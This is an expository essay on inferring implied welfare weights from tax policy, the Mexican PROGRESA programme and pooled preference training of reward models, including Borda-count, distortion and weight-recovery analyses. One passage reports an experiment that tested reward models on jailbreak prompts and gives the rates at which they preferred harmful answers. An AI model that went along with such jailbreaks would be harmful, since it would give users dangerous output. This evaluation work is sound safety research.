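Reading the weights as values would still be attractive, because it would replace a philosophical argument with a measurement. Lockwood and Weinzierl tested how well this works by inferring the weights behind US federal income taxes from 1979 to 2010. They used official data on eight income groups and assumed an elasticity of 0.3.

The implied weight on the top 1% of earners was above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010, against a population average of 1. Everyone up to the 80th percentile had nearly the same weight. Tax theorists, by contrast, often assume logarithmic utility, which gives a household on \$60,000 a third of the weight of one on \$20,000 and gives the top 1% almost none.

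The weights also jumped after Congress passed a tax reform in 1986 that cut the top rate from 50% to 28%. With $a = 1.5$ and $e = 0.3$, the top-rate formula would move the implied weight on the rich from 0.55 to 0.825. Lockwood and Weinzierl's estimates rise markedly between 1980 and 1990. Americans' moral views probably didn't change that much in a few years. The reform also closed loopholes, so the tax rate that rich people faced in practice may have fallen by less than the official rate, and part of the jump may not be real. But in that case the earlier weights were wrong, and someone looking only at the official rates in 1980 couldn't have known.

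Lockwood and Weinzierl describe the result as a trilemma. At most two of these statements can be true:

- Tax policy reveals what society values.
- People believe that the elasticity is in the range that economists usually find, up to about 0.4.
- Society gives very little weight to additional income for the richest.

The weight on the rich would have stayed near zero after 1986 only if tax policymakers believed the elasticity was 1.0 or more. Lockwood and Weinzierl found no evidence that they did. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress, used a range of 0.1 to 0.3 in both 1978 and 2012.

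So either policy misrepresents the public or the public is kinder to the rich than economists assume. In Gallup polls from 1992 to 2014, a substantial majority said that upper-income people paid too little tax. In another survey, only about 35% of Americans thought that politics reflected the interests of average citizens. Both findings suggest that policy misrepresents the public. Yet when Lockwood and Weinzierl put Gallup's question to 200 people online, far fewer answered "too little" if they had first seen each income group's share of federal taxes. This is weak evidence because only about 50 people took each version of the survey, and Lockwood and Weinzierl regard the question as unresolved.

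Using the weights implied by taxes in 2010, Lockwood and Weinzierl estimated that Americans would have given up only 4.3% of the growth since 1980 to have all incomes grow at the same rate. With the weights implied by taxes in 1980, the estimate is three times as large. Anyone who took the weights as society's values would have to explain why the estimate depends so much on which year's taxes are used.

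Hendren's interpretation avoids most of this problem. His weight for the top is also about 0.65, but he interprets it as a cost of transfer, which depends on how people actually react to taxes. Inferring anyone's values also requires knowing how they believed people would react and whether they were free to act on that belief.

### Telling benefit apart from favour

Income taxes are a fairly simple case, since they depend mainly on income and mainly affect what people can spend. Many other policies depend on several characteristics and affect several outcomes. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) extends the method to any policy that ranks people or selects some of them for a benefit.

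A hospital that treats older patients first may care more about older people, or it may expect the treatment to help them more. The order of treatment alone doesn't show which. Similarly, if a programme enrols poor households first, the weights behind it depend on how much each household benefits. If all households benefit equally, the programme gives the poor a higher weight. If the poor benefit more, the weights may be equal. If the poor benefit much more but get only slightly higher priority, the programme implicitly gives the rich a higher weight.

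Björkegren and colleagues write the social value of enrolling household $i$ as

$$\Delta S_i = w(x_i)\Big(b_0 + \sum_j b_j\,\Delta v_{ij}\Big)$$

where $\Delta v_{ij}$ is the effect of the programme on outcome $j$ for that household, and $b_j$ is the value that the policy places on that outcome. The constant $b_0$ is the value of giving the benefit regardless of its measured effects. The welfare weight $w$ depends on the household's characteristics, $x_i$.

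They begin by estimating the effects, $\Delta v_{ij}$, ideally from a randomised trial. This shows how much each kind of household gains, without using the policy's ranking at all. Then they look for the values of $w$ and $b$ that best explain the ranking. Their model assumes that the policy places households in order of $\Delta S_i$, with some random error. The chance that household $i$ takes the next place in the queue is

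$$P_i = \frac{\exp(\Delta S_i)}{\sum_k \exp(\Delta S_k)}$$

where the sum covers household $i$ and everyone ranked below it. Multiplying these chances for every place gives the probability of the whole ranking, and the best estimates are the ones that make this probability as high as possible. Economists call this a ranked logit. With only two households, it is the same as the Bradley–Terry formula, with the value of enrolling each household in place of a response's utility.

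The researchers also need an exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that at least one characteristic changes how much a household benefits but not the weight the policy gives it. Without this assumption, the weights alone could explain any ranking, and there would be no way to tell whether the gains mattered. The restriction lets the researchers compare households that have the same weight but different gains. If the households with larger gains rank higher, the policy must place some value on those gains.

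### The case of PROGRESA

The method was tried on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997. It paid poor households about 197 pesos a month, then roughly \$20, if their children went to school and the family saw a doctor. Officials ranked households by a poverty score based on factors such as income, housing, family structure and whether the family spoke an indigenous language.

The programme also included a trial, in which the government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000. By comparing the two groups, Björkegren and colleagues estimated that PROGRESA raised consumption by about 16% and slightly reduced illness among young children, but had almost no effect on school attendance. Consumption rose considerably more in indigenous households than in others. For the exclusion restriction, the researchers used details of who lived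 in the household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, which helped to predict gains but which they thought unlikely to affect how much the government valued a child's welfare.

The table shows the results for 7,767 households with children, along with weights the researchers later obtained for a revised score and from a survey of Mexican residents. All figures are on a logarithmic scale, where zero means a characteristic makes no difference.

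| Characteristic | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied weight, 1999 score | Implied weight, 2003 score | Weight stated by residents, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | +0.606 | −0.174 | +0.062 | +0.065 |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each additional household member | +0.116 | +0.104 | +0.086 | +0.015 |
| Each year of the household head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 | −0.001 | +0.004 |
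| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

The programme gave Indigenous households priority, but less than their larger gains would have justified. After accounting for those gains, the implied weight on Indigenous households is 0.84 times that on other households, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 0.96. An analysis that ignored differences in benefit would put it at 1.83 times the weight on otherwise similar households. If the programme had valued the same outcomes and weighted every household equally, Indigenous households' priority on the table's scale would have been 1.987, more than three times what it was.

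The interval understates the uncertainty about this weight's sign. The weight turns positive if the researchers measure consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or if they look only at who was eligible and ignore the ranking. If they leave consumption out of the benefits, the estimate returns to roughly the raw priority. As long as gains in consumption count, though, the ranking by itself still greatly exaggerates how much the programme favoured indigenous households.

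The priority given to poorer, larger and less educated households mostly remains after the correction, so larger gains don't fully explain it. The method also estimates the weight the policy gave each outcome. About 55% of the programme's implied value came from handing over the money itself and 45% from higher consumption. Health and schooling together made up less than 1%, although official documents had emphasised both. These two estimates are imprecise, and consumption may be a proxy for something harder to measure, such as a family's need.

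The way officials made the score helps explain the gap between stated aims and implied values. They classified households as poor or not poor by income per person, then found a combination of other characteristics that predicted this classification. The procedure did not account for how much each household would gain. The implied weights are thus a by-product of a statistical method for predicting poverty, and officials may not have intended them. Björkegren and colleagues add that even policymakers who do think about benefits may have mistaken beliefs about them, and then the implied weights won't match their values.

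They therefore propose using the method as an audit, in which people compare the implied weights with the weights they want. The residents they surveyed in 2023 wanted a slightly higher weight for indigenous households, which the 2003 score gave but the 1999 score did not. The residents also cared more about children's health than either score implied. A government can run the same check on a proposed policy before adopting it. For instance, a policy that aimed only to improve schooling would have put richer and smaller households first, which few supporters of an anti-poverty programme would have expected.

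The audit needs evidence about benefits that doesn't come from the ranking itself. PROGRESA had a randomised trial of several hundred villages, and auditing a reward model this way will require an equivalent. Without one, researchers can assume how much each outcome is worth and solve for the weights, or assume equal weights and solve for the outcomes' values, but the answer then depends partly on what they assumed.

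## What weights does pooled preference training give people by default?

At the simplest level, pooled training weights raters by how many comparisons they make. A rater who makes 200 comparisons counts ten times as much as one who makes 20, unless the developer divides each rater's terms in the loss by that rater's number of comparisons.

This can reverse a result. In the benefits-form example, the plain response won 62.5% of the comparisons when newcomers and professionals each made half of them. If each newcomer makes 20 comparisons and each professional makes 200, the plain response wins only 33%, and the reward model scores the terse response 0.69 higher. The newcomers then supply one eleventh of the data, so their data weight is 0.09. The welfare weight that would justify this difference in scores is even lower, about 0.06.

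Dividing by each rater's total doesn't fully solve the problem, because a rater's share can vary from one kind of prompt to another. If only a few people are willing to rate medical questions, their preferences will largely determine how the model answers those questions, no matter how many other people rated jokes.

### Votes barely grow with the stakes

Even if everyone makes the same number of comparisons on the same prompts, the logistic curve limits the influence of strong preferences, as it did for the newcomers. The table shows by how much.

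| Gain from the preferred response | Chance of choosing it | Votes above an even split, per unit of gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.12 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.06 |

Someone who gains 4 units moves the vote only about twice as far from an even split as someone who gains 1, so each unit of gain counts most for people who are nearly indifferent.

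*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 90% of people prefer one response by half a unit, while the other 10% find it offensive and lose 10.5 units. The response makes people worse off by 0.6 units on average, yet it wins 56% of comparisons.

There is also a reason to cap the influence of strong preferences. If influence rose in proportion to intensity, a few fanatics could determine a model's answers to everyone. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) makes this point, although its main example is about people whose strong preferences deserve more attention than they get.

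### Pooled training ranks responses by Borda count

With only two responses, the reward model can reproduce the vote share exactly. With three or more, a single score for each response usually can't match every pairwise share when groups disagree, so training produces a compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved which compromise minimizes the loss.

Let $P(y \succ y')$ be the share of pooled choices that favour $y$ over $y'$, and let $D$ be the distribution from which the developer draws the responses to compare. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of beating a response drawn from $D$:

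$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

The theorem is that pooled training gives $y$ a higher score than $y'$ exactly when $y$ has a higher Borda count. The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind in the eighteenth century.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, a small change to any one response's score cannot improve the fit. Setting the derivative to zero gives

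$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)\big] = B(y)$$

The left side is the average win rate that the reward model predicts for $y$, and the right side is its actual average win rate. All responses face the same pool of opponents, so the left side is the same increasing function of the score for each of them. A response with a higher actual win rate must therefore have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to rank players in a tournament.

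Shirali and colleagues showed that the theorem also covers direct preference optimization (DPO). In DPO, the ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability before training follows the Borda count.

The proof makes three idealising assumptions: there are enough comparisons to know every share, the developer draws the two responses in a pair independently from the same pool, and each response can have any score. An actual reward model scores every response with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that such a model can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. If the developer takes a majority vote among raters before training, training instead ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win, which is called the Copeland rule.

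### The Pell Grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains an assistant to help high-school students apply to college, and asks its customers which responses they find helpful. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for students who need the grant to afford college.

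They suggest that 80% of the users might have high incomes. To add some invented utilities, suppose that information about the grant is worth 10 units to a low-income student and costs a high-income student 1 unit. The average gain is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$, so the assistant should include it if everyone's gains count equally. But the share of choices in its favour is

$$0.2\,\sigma(10) + 0.8\,\sigma(-1) \approx 0.415$$

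and the reward model gives it the lower score. Even this share depends on high-income students choosing the information 27% of the time against their own preference. If everyone chose without error, it would be 20%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled training can put some pair of responses in the wrong order even if, in every pair, most choices favour the response with the higher average utility. They also prove that pooled training does rank responses by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because people disagree about the grant far more than about ordinary advice. A developer who sees only anonymous comparisons has no general way to tell whether the condition holds. No algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data,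 however much of it there is.

If raters always choose the response they prefer, a response's Borda count is its average percentile in the raters' own rankings. A percentile can't go above 100, so a rater's top response adds no more to this average if it changes their life than if it narrowly beats the next one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility to every rater equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, its utility is twice its number for half the raters and zero for the other half, so its average utility still equals its number. A response at 0.9 then has a Borda count of about 0.5, the same as a response at 0.4. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from average utility, as the theorem predicts.

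They also trained reward models on real comparisons of chatbot responses, but here they pooled two sets of instructions, not two groups of people. In half the comparisons, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher for 52.4% of the prompts, the one trained only on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the pooled one for 25.1%. Pooling produced a compromise between the two criteria that no one had specified. The experiment doesn't establish that this compromise matched the Borda count.

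### Why the medium summary wins

Pooled training can also favour a response that is few people's first choice. Shirali and colleagues consider three groups of equal size. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. The Borda counts below assume that each length is compared equally often with each of the other two.

| Summary | Utility, long group | Utility, short group | Utility, medium group | Average utility | Borda count |
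|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.498 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.503 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.498 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility and the highest Borda count. They get most of the medium group's votes against short summaries, and most of the long group's too, because that group prefers medium to short. The short group loses 3 units but can do little more than vote against medium summaries. A weighted sum of utilities would rank medium first only if the medium group had more than half the total weight.

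Medium wins by a tiny margin, with a score gap of only 0.013. If the three lengths start out equally likely and $\beta = 1$, the trained model writes medium summaries 34% of the time, compared with 26% if it had learned the average utilities. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes them 36% of the time, compared with less than 2%. Pooled training therefore pushes the model only slightly towards medium, and most of the loss comes from failing to learn that short and long summaries are better on average. The margin is small partly because people with mild preferences often choose the response they like less. If everyone always chose the summary they liked better, medium would win two thirds of its comparisons.

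A utilitarian would call medium the wrong choice, but someone who cares most about the worst-off group would choose it, because a short or long summary leaves two of the three groups with nothing. The Borda count favours breadth of acceptability over depth of support, as Halpern and colleagues put it, and its critics have long complained that this rewards blandness. It gives no special weight to the worst off, and in the Pell Grant example its result is worse for them.

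### The choice of comparisons affects the result

The Borda count depends on $D$, which reflects how the developer gathers responses and has nothing to do with what anyone wants. Shirali and colleagues show how sensitive it can be with two equally large groups and three responses:

| Response | Utility, first group | Utility, second group | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
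| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Response 2 has the highest average utility and narrowly beats response 1 head to head, with 50.2% of the votes. Against response 3, however, response 1 wins 57% of the time and response 2 only 52%, because the first group much prefers response 3 to response 2. Comparisons with response 3 therefore help response 1 more. If the developer draws responses 1 and 2 equally often, response 2 ranks first when response 3 makes up 2% of the draws, but response 1 ranks first when it makes up 4%. The ranking changes even though nobody's preferences do, and collecting more data in the same proportions would not correct the ranking.

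A language model generating the candidate responses may paraphrase one answer a dozen times and give another only once. Halpern and colleagues point out that these near-duplicates can change the scores, even though the number of paraphrases isn't evidence of what people want. In the example above, adding copies of response 3 would give the first group its favourite and leave the second group worse off.

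Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys to see how often this might matter with real preferences. One question asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, on a four-point scale from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers divided the respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who were neither or wouldn't say (7%), and inferred each group's utility for each answer from how often the group gave it. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. But when all answers were equally likely to appear in a comparison, the third answer on the scale had the highest Borda count, although every group ranked it second or third. Changing the mix of comparisons by 20 percentage points was enough to change which answer had the highest Borda count.

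The researchers picked this question to illustrate the problem, so it isn't typical. Of 1,519 questions in 19 surveys, 306 (20%) had a Borda ranking that could change with the mix of comparisons, and 136 (9%) had a top answer that could change. In half of the 306, a shift of less than 23 percentage points was enough. Survey answers are an imperfect stand-in for chatbot responses, because someone who doesn't want an electric car isn't expressing a view about what a chatbot should tell other people.

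Pooling did less damage in an experiment with a language model. Shirali and colleagues relabelled a set of chatbot responses as if three groups of raters had judged them, one favouring long texts, one short and one in between. A reward model trained on the pooled labels agreed with the groups' average utility on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on labels that all three simulated groups agreed on raised this to 93.9%. The figures for DPO were lower, at 67.4% and 71.7%. Reward models learn length easily, and the groups were artificial, so the effect may be much larger or smaller with real disagreements.

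### A model that answers like a randomly drawn rater

The Borda theorem describes how pooled training ranks responses, but not how much each person gains or loses from the trained model. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, everyone fares exactly as well as if the system answered each query by picking a rater at random and copying that rater's choice.

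They describe each response by a list of numerical features and assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of these features. For a query $z$ with two possible responses, let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between their features. Person $n$ then gains $\alpha_z \cdot \theta_n$ from getting the first response instead of the second, where $\theta_n$ holds that person's weights on the features. The reward model has weights $\theta$ of its own, and the trained model gives the first response with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta)$. Compared with tossing a coin for every query, person $n$ gains

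$$U_n = \theta_n \cdot \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big]$$

Now let $\mu_z$ be the share of raters' choices that went to the first response. Training on the pooled comparisons stops when

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\,\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\,\mu_z\big]$$

This lets us replace $\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta)$ with $\mu_z$ in the formula for $U_n$ for every person. $\mu_z$ is the chance that a randomly drawn rater picks the first response. The chance of drawing a particular rater is that rater's share of the comparisons, so someone who made 200 comparisons is ten times as likely to be drawn as someone who made 20. Wojtowicz and colleagues write that pooled training sets these chances "implicitly through who enters the labeling pool".

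The equivalence holds on average over all queries. The model may treat a given query quite differently from how a random rater would, as long as the differences cancel out in each person's total. The equivalence also requires the queries in training to match those in actual use. For example, OpenAI's limit of 200 prompts per user would have made heavy users' prompts a smaller share of its training data than of its actual traffic.

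The result also assumes that the model gives responses in proportion to the raters' votes, as it does with two equally likely responses and $\beta = 1$. In the Pell Grant example, students would then see information about the grant 41.5% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, they would see it only 3% of the time. Drawing a rater at random gives a minority its preferred response on some queries, but optimizing the model more strongly for reward eliminates most of those cases.

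Drawing raters at random can also lose a lot of welfare. If a few people care enormously about something and the majority mildly wants the opposite, the majority will usually get its way. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the share of achievable welfare lost can come arbitrarily close to 100%. Losses this large didn't generally arise in the four sets of real choices they examined, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. Random draws lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare there. In the chatbot data, which covers 2,387 raters, some people did worse than they would have with a coin toss, even under the policy that maximised total welfare, so pooling wasn't the only cause. The researchers inferred the strength of people's preferences from how consistently they chose. The logistic curve compresses that information, so they may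 have missed some extreme stakes.

### How much average utility can pooling lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) look for guarantees that hold whatever people's preferences are. They measure a method's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 means that the method always delivers the best achievable average utility, and a distortion of 2 means that it always delivers at least half of it.

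The paper assumes that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model. A rater with utility function $u$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(y) - u(y'))\big)$, where $\eta$ measures how decisively people choose. The paper calls this parameter $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and treats one prompt at a time.

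If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\eta}+1}{e^{\eta}-1}$$

when there are many possible responses. At $\eta = 4$, where people choose the best possible response over the worst possible one 98% of the time, this is $2 \times 55.6/53.6$, or about 2.1. The same number is hidden in the table of votes per unit of gain. A very small gain earns 0.25 votes per unit and a gain of 4 earns 0.12, and the ratio between them is 2.1. The bound measures how far the logistic curve departs from a straight line.

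An example shows why no method can do better. Suppose 1% of people have a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for all the others. Everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special response and about 0.005 for each of the others. At $\eta = 4$, every pair of responses splits the vote evenly, so the data can't be used to identify the special response, even though its average utility is 2.1 times that of any other. The absolute loss is only about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a high distortion doesn't always mean that people lose much.

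Gölz and colleagues compare how close RLHF, DPO and Nash learning from human feedback come to the bound. RLHF and DPO are equivalent in their analysis. Nash learning uses the pairwise vote shares directly, rather than a score for each response, to search for a model whose responses would win at least half the time against those of any rival model.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift from the starting model | Distortion with a limit on drift |
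|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | Equal to the bound: 2.1 at $\eta = 4$ | Equal to the bound |
| RLHF and DPO | Above the bound and at most its square: between 2.1 and 4.3 at $\eta = 4$ | Grows at least exponentially with $\eta$ |

The limit on drift is a cap on the KL divergence, and it plays the same role as the KL penalty. It hurts RLHF because the scores may be accurate for responses the model can rarely give and inaccurate for the rest. Suppose 93% of people have utilities of 0.25 for response A, 0 for B and 1 for C, while the other 7% have a utility of 1 for B and 0 for the others. Suppose also that nearly every comparison involving A or B is against C. At $\eta = 4$, B beats C 8.5% of the time and A beats C 7.9% of the time, so B gets a higher score than A. This wouldn't matter if the model could give C. But if the starting model almost never produces C, the cap leaves only A and B,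 and RLHF trains the model to give B. The average utility of B is 0.07, compared with 0.23 for A. In a similar example at $\eta = 8$, the average utility of A is about 100 times that of B.

If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit at any value of $\eta$. These are worst-case results, and the bad ones depend on the developer comparing responses that the starting model rarely writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the starting model itself.

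Nash learning has the better guarantee, and its result doesn't depend on how often each response appears in the data. In the example with three responses and two groups, it would choose response 2 whatever the mix of comparisons. But it still works from vote shares, so it accounts for the stakes no better than pooled training does. Without a limit on drift, it would choose the medium summary every time, since medium beats both alternatives head to head. In the Pell Grant example, it would never mention the grant.

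## Can the weights behind a trained reward model be recovered?

Auditing a reward model the way economists audit a tax schedule would mean assuming that its scores are optimal for some set of welfare weights, then solving for those weights. Björkegren and colleagues could recover the weights behind PROGRESA because a randomised trial had shown what each kind of household gained. For a reward model, the nearest substitute for such a trial is a set of comparisons that records who made each one.

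No published study appears to have recovered the weights behind a language model's reward model. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) lists the general problem of finding the welfare function that a given policy optimises as future work. An earlier paper on classifiers, *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019), works backwards from a set of decisions about people to find the weights under which those decisions would maximise welfare. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) proves that an algorithm can learn how a policymaker combines people's utilities from a manageable number of past judgements, even noisy ones, provided it already knows the utilities.

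Wojtowicz and colleagues come closest to recovering the weights. They estimated a separate utility function for each person in their chatbot data, but then went from chosen weights to the resulting model. The procedure below goes from the model back to the weights, using invented utilities as an illustration.

### Solving backwards from the scores

The auditor sorts raters into groups and fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each group's comparisons. For any two responses to a prompt, this gives the gap in utility for group $g$, written $\Delta u_g$, which the auditor can set beside the gap in the reward model's scores, $\Delta r$. The next step is to find the non-negative numbers $v_g$ that bring the weighted sum of the groups' gaps as close as possible to the scores:

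$$\min_{v_g \ge 0}\; \sum_{\text{pairs}} \Big(\Delta r - \sum_g v_g\,\Delta u_g\Big)^2, \qquad w_g = \frac{v_g}{\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \sum_g v_g$$

Dividing by the total, $\kappa$, makes the weights $w_g$ add up to one. $\kappa$ only sets the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doesn't change the ranking of responses, and a developer who also doubles $\beta$ gets the same trained model.

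With enough varied pairs of responses, the data determine $\kappa$ along with the weights. A single pair gives only one equation, so the auditor has to fix $\kappa$ in advance. The calculation for the benefits form implicitly set it to 1. Equal weights with $\kappa = 0.34$ would have reproduced the learned gap of 0.51 just as well, so the newcomers' implied weight of 0.30 depends on assuming $\kappa = 1$.

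The recovered weights also depend on which groups the auditor chooses. If two groups want the same things, the auditor can recover only their combined weight from the scores. If the auditor leaves out a characteristic that matters, its influence will appear in the weight on something correlated with it. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a racially biased policy that seems to favour a particular income level when the analyst ignores race.

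### A minority with more at stake

Suppose 80% of raters prefer response A to response B by 1 unit of utility, and the other 20% prefer B by 6 units. Everyone makes the same number of comparisons. On average, A is the worse response:

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 6 = -0.4$$

The share of pooled choices that go to A is

$$0.8\,\sigma(1) + 0.2\,\sigma(-6) \approx 0.585$$

so the reward model scores A higher, by $\ln(0.585/0.415) \approx 0.345$. With $\kappa = 1$, the minority's implied weight $w$ solves

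$$(1-w) - 6w = 0.345 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w \approx 0.094$$

The reward model behaves as if a unit of gain to someone in the majority counted 2.4 times as much as a unit to someone in the minority, although every rater's data had the same weight in training. The minority makes up a fifth of the raters but has less than a tenth of the total weight implied by the model's behavior.

This result is more robust than the one for the benefits form, because the reward model and the average put the responses in opposite orders. Ranking A first is optimal only if $1-w \ge 6w$, so the minority's weight $w$ is at most one seventh, or 14.3%. No positive scale factor could make the ranking consistent with a weight of 20%.

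Training reaches an optimum, but that optimum is the best fit to the comparisons, not the maximum of a weighted sum of utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how this differs from an optimum for welfare by asking how total welfare would change if one source of training data counted slightly more. When pooled training ends, these effects average to zero across all the data, whereas if the data weights were the best ones for welfare, each source's effect would be zero.

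In the example, giving slightly more weight to the minority's comparisons would raise average utility, and giving more to the majority's would lower it. These effects cancel only because the majority supplies four times as much data. The implied weight of 9.4% therefore describes how the model behaves and is not evidence of what the developer intended.

### The weights that justify a medium summary

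The same inversion works for the three summary lengths in the example by Shirali and colleagues, where pooled training ranked medium first. A medium summary is worth 1 unit to every group, so its weighted utility is 1 whatever the weights are. A short summary is worth 4 units to the group that likes short ones and nothing to anyone else, so its weighted utility is $4w_{\text{short}}$. A long one is worth $4w_{\text{long}}$. Medium is the best choice only if

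$$4w_{\text{short}} \le 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 4w_{\text{long}} \le 1$$

Each of those groups can then have at most a quarter of the weight, which leaves at least half for the third group, whose members gain just 1 unit from getting their favourite. Many sets of weights satisfy these limits, including 10% each for the first two groups and 80% for the third. The learned scores are more informative than the ranking. With $\kappa = 1$, the gap of 0.013 in favour of medium implies weights of about 24.7%, 24.7% and 50.6%.

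So the third of the raters who are nearly indifferent would need half the weight. But the only evidence that they are nearly indifferent is that they choose medium 73% of the time. Perhaps they care about length as much as everyone else does and rate in a hurry.

### Strong preferences or steady choices?

Raters may also differ in precision, the parameter $\eta$ that Gölz and colleagues use for how decisively people choose. Comparisons reveal only the product of $\eta$ and the gap in utility. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which doubling the noise in a rater's choices lowers their accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%, the same drop that halving the gap in quality between the two options would cause.

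In the example with A and B, the minority chooses B 99.75% of the time. Its members may have 6 units at stake and a precision of 1, or 3 units at stake and a precision of 2. Both cases produce the same comparisons and therefore the same reward model. The table shows how the interpretation changes, with the majority's gap and $\kappa$ both held at 1.

| Minority's gap in favour of B | Average gain from A | Minority's implied weight | Highest minority weight at which A is still best |
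|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.40 | 9.4% | 14.3% |
| 3 | +0.20 | 16.4% | 25.0% |
| 2.28 | +0.34 | 20.0% | 30.5% |
| 1 | +0.60 | 32.8% | 50.0% |

If the gap is 3, A is better on average, and the model's ranking is the one a utilitarian would choose. If it is about 2.28, the model gives everybody equal weight. If it is 1, the minority has more than its share of the weight. The same trained model and the same set of comparisons are consistent with every row.

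The medium summary's ranking could change just as easily. If the third group gained 3 units from medium summaries and were three times as noisy as the others, the data would look the same, but medium would have the highest average utility. If the other two groups had equal weights, medium would be the best choice as long as the third group had at least a quarter of the total weight.

Setting each person's precision to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because it defines stakes by how steadily people choose. Other conventions of this kind don't solve it either. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising models, describes each user's preferences as weights on several reward functions. It makes these weights add up to one and attributes all remaining differences in decisiveness to noise. This works well for predicting what a user will choose, but using it to compare users would rely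 on everyone's weights having the same total, which is true only by definition.

The problem arises even within one person. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone will choose a response with an obvious spelling mistake corrected over the uncorrected one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. They prove that no algorithm given only which response is better can always find the model a person would like best, because those comparisons don't show how much the person would give up on one prompt for an improvement on another.

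### Candidates for a common unit

An auditor of a reward model needs something that could play the role of the dollar in tax theory.

Range normalization is the easiest candidate to apply, because it needs no new data beyond each person's estimated utilities. It gives everyone's favourite response a utility of 1 and their least favourite a utility of 0. With only two responses, the majority and the minority then have the same gap (last row of the table). Among the summaries, medium has an average utility of 0.5, compared with 0.33 for short and long, so pooled training correctly ranks it first. Using this method means assuming that everyone has the same amount at stake overall, so a student who can't afford college without a Pell Grant would count the same as one who finds the subject boring. The result also depends on which responses are on the list. Adding one that a group finds deeply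 offensive widens that group's range, which shrinks its normalized gaps between the other responses.

Raters can score a response directly, for example from 0 to 100. Two people who both give an 80 may not mean the same thing, and the evidence that raters use such scales consistently is poor. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, review decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or preferred one option in a direct choice and then rated the other higher. They also note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Checking each rater's consistency won't reveal this difference, because both may be perfectly consistent.

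When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points out of 100. Those raters' errors were therefore not just random noise that averages out. But removing the raters also gives their data zero weight, so this kind of quality control is partly a decision about whose views count.

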